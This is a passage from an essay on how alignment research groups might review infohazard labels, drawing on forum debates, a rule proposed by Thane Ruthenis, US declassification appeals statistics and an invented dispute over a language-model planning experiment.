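The hardest part of these procedures may be finding the reviewers. In the discussion *How to disclose a new x-risk* (existential risk), one participant advised people who discover one to leave the details out of their first message. Another knew of no organisation that handled these disclosures and recommended talking to someone senior at the foundation Open Philanthropy. But a participant in the biosecurity debate complained that the foundation's staff had too little time for newcomers to learn their reasoning through individual conversations. They suggested a hotline that people could text to ask whether something was an infohazard and where they could discuss it.

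Open Philanthropy also funded much of the work it would be reviewing. Researchers might hesitate to dispute their funder's verdict, and a funder has opinions about which agendas deserve money. A funder may therefore not count as an independent reviewer, even if it knows far more than anyone else available.

Reviewers who have no such ties may still share the leaders' views. In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, one commenter wanted the wider AI research community to help write the guidelines, since they would affect its work. Kosoy disagreed, believing that most of what that community does is actively harmful, and wanted to withhold results from it in particular. This makes sense for someone who fears faster AI progress, but it leaves a small pool of reviewers, most of whom already share the same view of the risk and may not notice when a label depends on that view. A group could ask a machine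 learning engineer outside alignment whether the general technique has already failed, without explaining why, though a good engineer may guess the reason.

Each reviewer also adds a chance of a leak, but with a single reviewer, bad judgement may be the greater danger. In the base-rate example, a flagged idea has a 12 percent chance of being hazardous. Let $H$ again be the harm of publishing a hazardous idea, measured against one unit of benefit from a harmless one. A reviewer who clears three-quarters of harmless ideas brings an expected benefit of 0.66 per flagged idea. If the reviewer has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the expected harm from leaks is $0.0012H$. If the reviewer also clears one hazardous idea in 20 by mistake, that adds $0.006H$, five times as much. Review is then worthwhile as long as $H$ is below about 92. On these invented numbers, a group should care more about whether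 a reviewer understands AI than whether they have ever leaked a secret.

Written guidance can save reviewers some time. Two biosecurity specialists wrote a manual on infohazards for reading groups because they kept repeating the same advice to newcomers. One of them expected that some critics would want firmer rules, others would think so much caution encourages deference, and others might worry that telling newcomers to be careful signals that there is something dangerous to find.

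### A rule about other people's views of the risk

Reviewers and leaders are also more willing to share secrets if they can trust the listener to keep them. To build that trust, Thane Ruthenis proposed in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* (2023) that people not pass on information others consider exfohazardous. Alignment researchers have very different ideas about how AI could go wrong, and the person closest to the truth may look ridiculous to almost everyone else. If all researchers feel free to pass on whatever they personally consider harmless, either the truly dangerous information gets out or people stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

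The rule applies only to information you know solely because other alignment researchers told you. You may discuss anything you already knew or later discover yourself. Ruthenis explained this limit by imagining a stranger who says that birds are an exfohazard and that you must never mention them. Nobody should have to obey that demand. Under the rule, telling you a secret doesn't make you any more likely to spread it, so you are fairly safe to confide in.

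The reader who called the rule a terrible policy feared that it would give any worried person a veto, so that Bob could silence everyone Alice told about her research. Another reader thought this was a misunderstanding, because only the views of the person who told you, in this case Alice, should count. Ruthenis confirmed this reading and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The objector then accepted the rule, though they thought the ordinary principle that you don't repeat what people would want you to keep to yourself covered it.

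The narrower rule still gives some power to leaders who share their ideas widely. If a leader told the whole team an unremarkable idea about planning and called it exfohazardous, everyone would have to stay silent unless they had already known it or discovered it independently. Proving where an idea came from can be difficult, as Kwa's team found when its members tried to separate their own ideas from Soares's. Ruthenis also noted the opposite problem, that someone who hears a secret can be nudged towards research that leads them to rediscover it, and may then wrongly feel free to share it.

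Another comment suggested making the duty temporary. If you would have found an idea yourself a week later, the person who told you should be able to keep you quiet for only a week. But each listener has to guess when the duty ends, and people who are eager to publish may guess too early. The rule would work better with an exception for one agreed outside reviewer, so that someone could challenge a secret without spreading it.

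None of this helps the researcher who wants to study planning. The lead hasn't told them anything, so they have nothing to keep confidential or show a reviewer.

### What a government appeals panel released

The US government has run an appeals system for classified documents since the 1990s and publishes the results. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document for release. If the agency refuses, and refuses again after an internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments and other parts of the government that handle secrets. They can read the document, and their decision is binding unless the President overrules it.

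The rate of release has varied widely. The table's earlier figures come from *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*, an early report on the panel's work, and from two National Archives publications, *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003) and *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY2004 Annual Report*. The later figures come from the 2019 National Archives forum and from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supports the panel.

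| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept classified as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions, from 1996 | 34 | 27 (79%) | 6 (18%) | 1 (3%) |
| 2002 | 101 | 11 (11%) | 56 (55%) | 34 (34%) |
| Fiscal year 2004 | 159 | 11 (7%) | 30 (19%) | 118 (74%) |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
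| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |
| All of 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |

From 1996 to 2019, the panel released, in whole or in part, about 75 percent of the documents it decided on. That is impressive, because its members work for the government and have good reason to take secrecy seriously. But it doesn't mean that 75 percent of US secrets are unnecessary, and it is even weaker evidence about hazard labels in alignment.

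People choose which documents to appeal. Historians usually ask for papers that matter to a book and seem likely to be released, which would raise the release rate. Agencies may lower it by releasing the obviously harmless documents at the first request, which leaves the panel with harder cases. A small group of experienced researchers also files most of the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). The three people who received the most documents between 2015 and 2019 won at least partial release of 363 out of 412, or 88 percent. They may be unusually good at choosing cases, but selecting people by how many documents they received also biases the rate upward.

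The panel also takes appeals out of order, giving weight to the oldest ones, to first-time appellants and to questions it hasn't considered before, and taking account of which of their own requests appellants care about most. It may have been stricter in the year when it kept 74 percent of documents classified, or it may have had a different mix of documents.

Many secrets also become harmless with time. LLRX notes that appeals routinely take more than a decade. In fiscal year 2024, the panel fully released a series of documents about US involvement in Laos in 1961, in a case whose number dates from 2014. Officials may have had good reason to keep them secret in 1961 but not 60 years later. The reason for withholding an idea about training AI could disappear after one year, because the field moves so quickly.

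Finally, a partial release can range from one paragraph to nearly the whole document. In 2024 the panel fully released 61 percent of the documents but only 32 percent of the pages, because the six documents it released in part were much longer than the rest.

The researcher's dispute with the lead is more like a challenge from an official who already has access to a secret but disputes its classification. ISOO reports only one such appeal in fiscal year 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency (NSA). The panel sided with the agency but told it to mark more precisely which portions of the information were classified. An outside reviewer could do the same for the planning project by agreeing that one experiment is dangerous and telling the lead to stop applying the label to the other three. The panel rarely hears these challenges, even though it gives them priority, perhaps because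 insiders agree with most classifications or don't want to challenge the people they work for.

Written rules about what to withhold can still leave out the reasons. US agencies keep guides that tell staff what to classify and for how long. ISOO (2024) examined 38 of them in fiscal year 2023 and found that about 18 percent had problems with the required date or event for declassification. About 13 percent didn't give a reason for classifying at least some of the information. If agencies with trained staff and inspectors make these mistakes, a small alignment group probably will too, unless somebody checks.

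A slow appeal can also work like a refusal. The panel decided 14 appeals in fiscal year 2024, while about 1,200 were waiting. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) says that more than half of the waiting cases exist because an agency missed a deadline. People can appeal if an agency hasn't answered their first request within a year, so an agency can't block a challenge forever by staying silent. Under a notice from August 2026, the panel can send such a case back with a new deadline. ISOO (2026) also requires agencies to update their guides after each ruling, so one successful appeal can change how they treat similar documents. An alignment group could copy both ideas with little effort. A researcher could go to the reviewer if the lead didn't reply within a month. If the reviewer overturned a label, that decision would count against similar labels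 later.

### One rejected proposal, handled in two ways

In this invented example, a researcher proposes four experiments on how language models plan, and the lead turns the proposal down. The lead is worried about the fourth experiment, which would measure how far ahead a model plans. A company could train models to plan further ahead by rewarding them for higher scores.

In the first version, the lead tells the researcher that one of the four experiments could give companies that train advanced models a useful training signal. The lead doesn't say which measurement is the problem, but shows the full reasoning to an outside reviewer, who agrees that the experiment is too risky for now. The reviewer also examines the lead's own project on AI critics and asks the lead to withhold one of its datasets for the same reason. The researcher may discuss published work on planning with anyone and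 may propose the other three experiments separately. The lead will revisit the decision in six months, or sooner if someone publishes a similar measurement. The group then decides that the other three experiments aren't worth funding without the fourth, and gives the researcher its estimate of their cost and value.

In the second version, the lead calls the proposal an infohazard and tells the researcher to stop talking about planning, even in conversations about published papers. The lead won't name a harm or say who might cause it. When the researcher asks for an outside reviewer, the lead says nobody outside the group would understand the danger. The project on AI critics continues, and the group publishes its data. Four months later, another laboratory publishes a similar measurement, but the lead says this changes nothing and doesn't explain why.

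| What the researcher can check | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lead name a harm and an audience? | Yes, a training signal for companies | No |
| Is the restriction as narrow as it could be? | Mostly, since it covers one experiment | No, it covers the whole subject |
| Does the lead's own project face the same test? | Yes, and it loses a dataset | No |
| Does the label cover published work? | No | Yes |
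| Could anything lift the label? | Yes, a date or a similar publication | Nothing the lead will name |

The proposal fails in both versions, and the fourth experiment is equally dangerous in each. In the first, the researcher can dispute the funding decision on its merits and knows when to raise the fourth experiment again. In the second, the lead has shielded the decision from criticism, even though the hazard was real.

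The second lead could still be sincere. They might believe that any hint about planning would help a competitor, and might have been too worried to notice that their own project carried a similar risk. The researcher could test this by asking them for a review date and one reader from another organisation, neither of which would require telling the researcher anything about the fourth experiment. The first lead might have chosen a friendly reviewer and given up a dataset that nobody wanted. To test this, the researcher could ask who chose the reviewer and whether that person had ever overturned one of the lead's labels.
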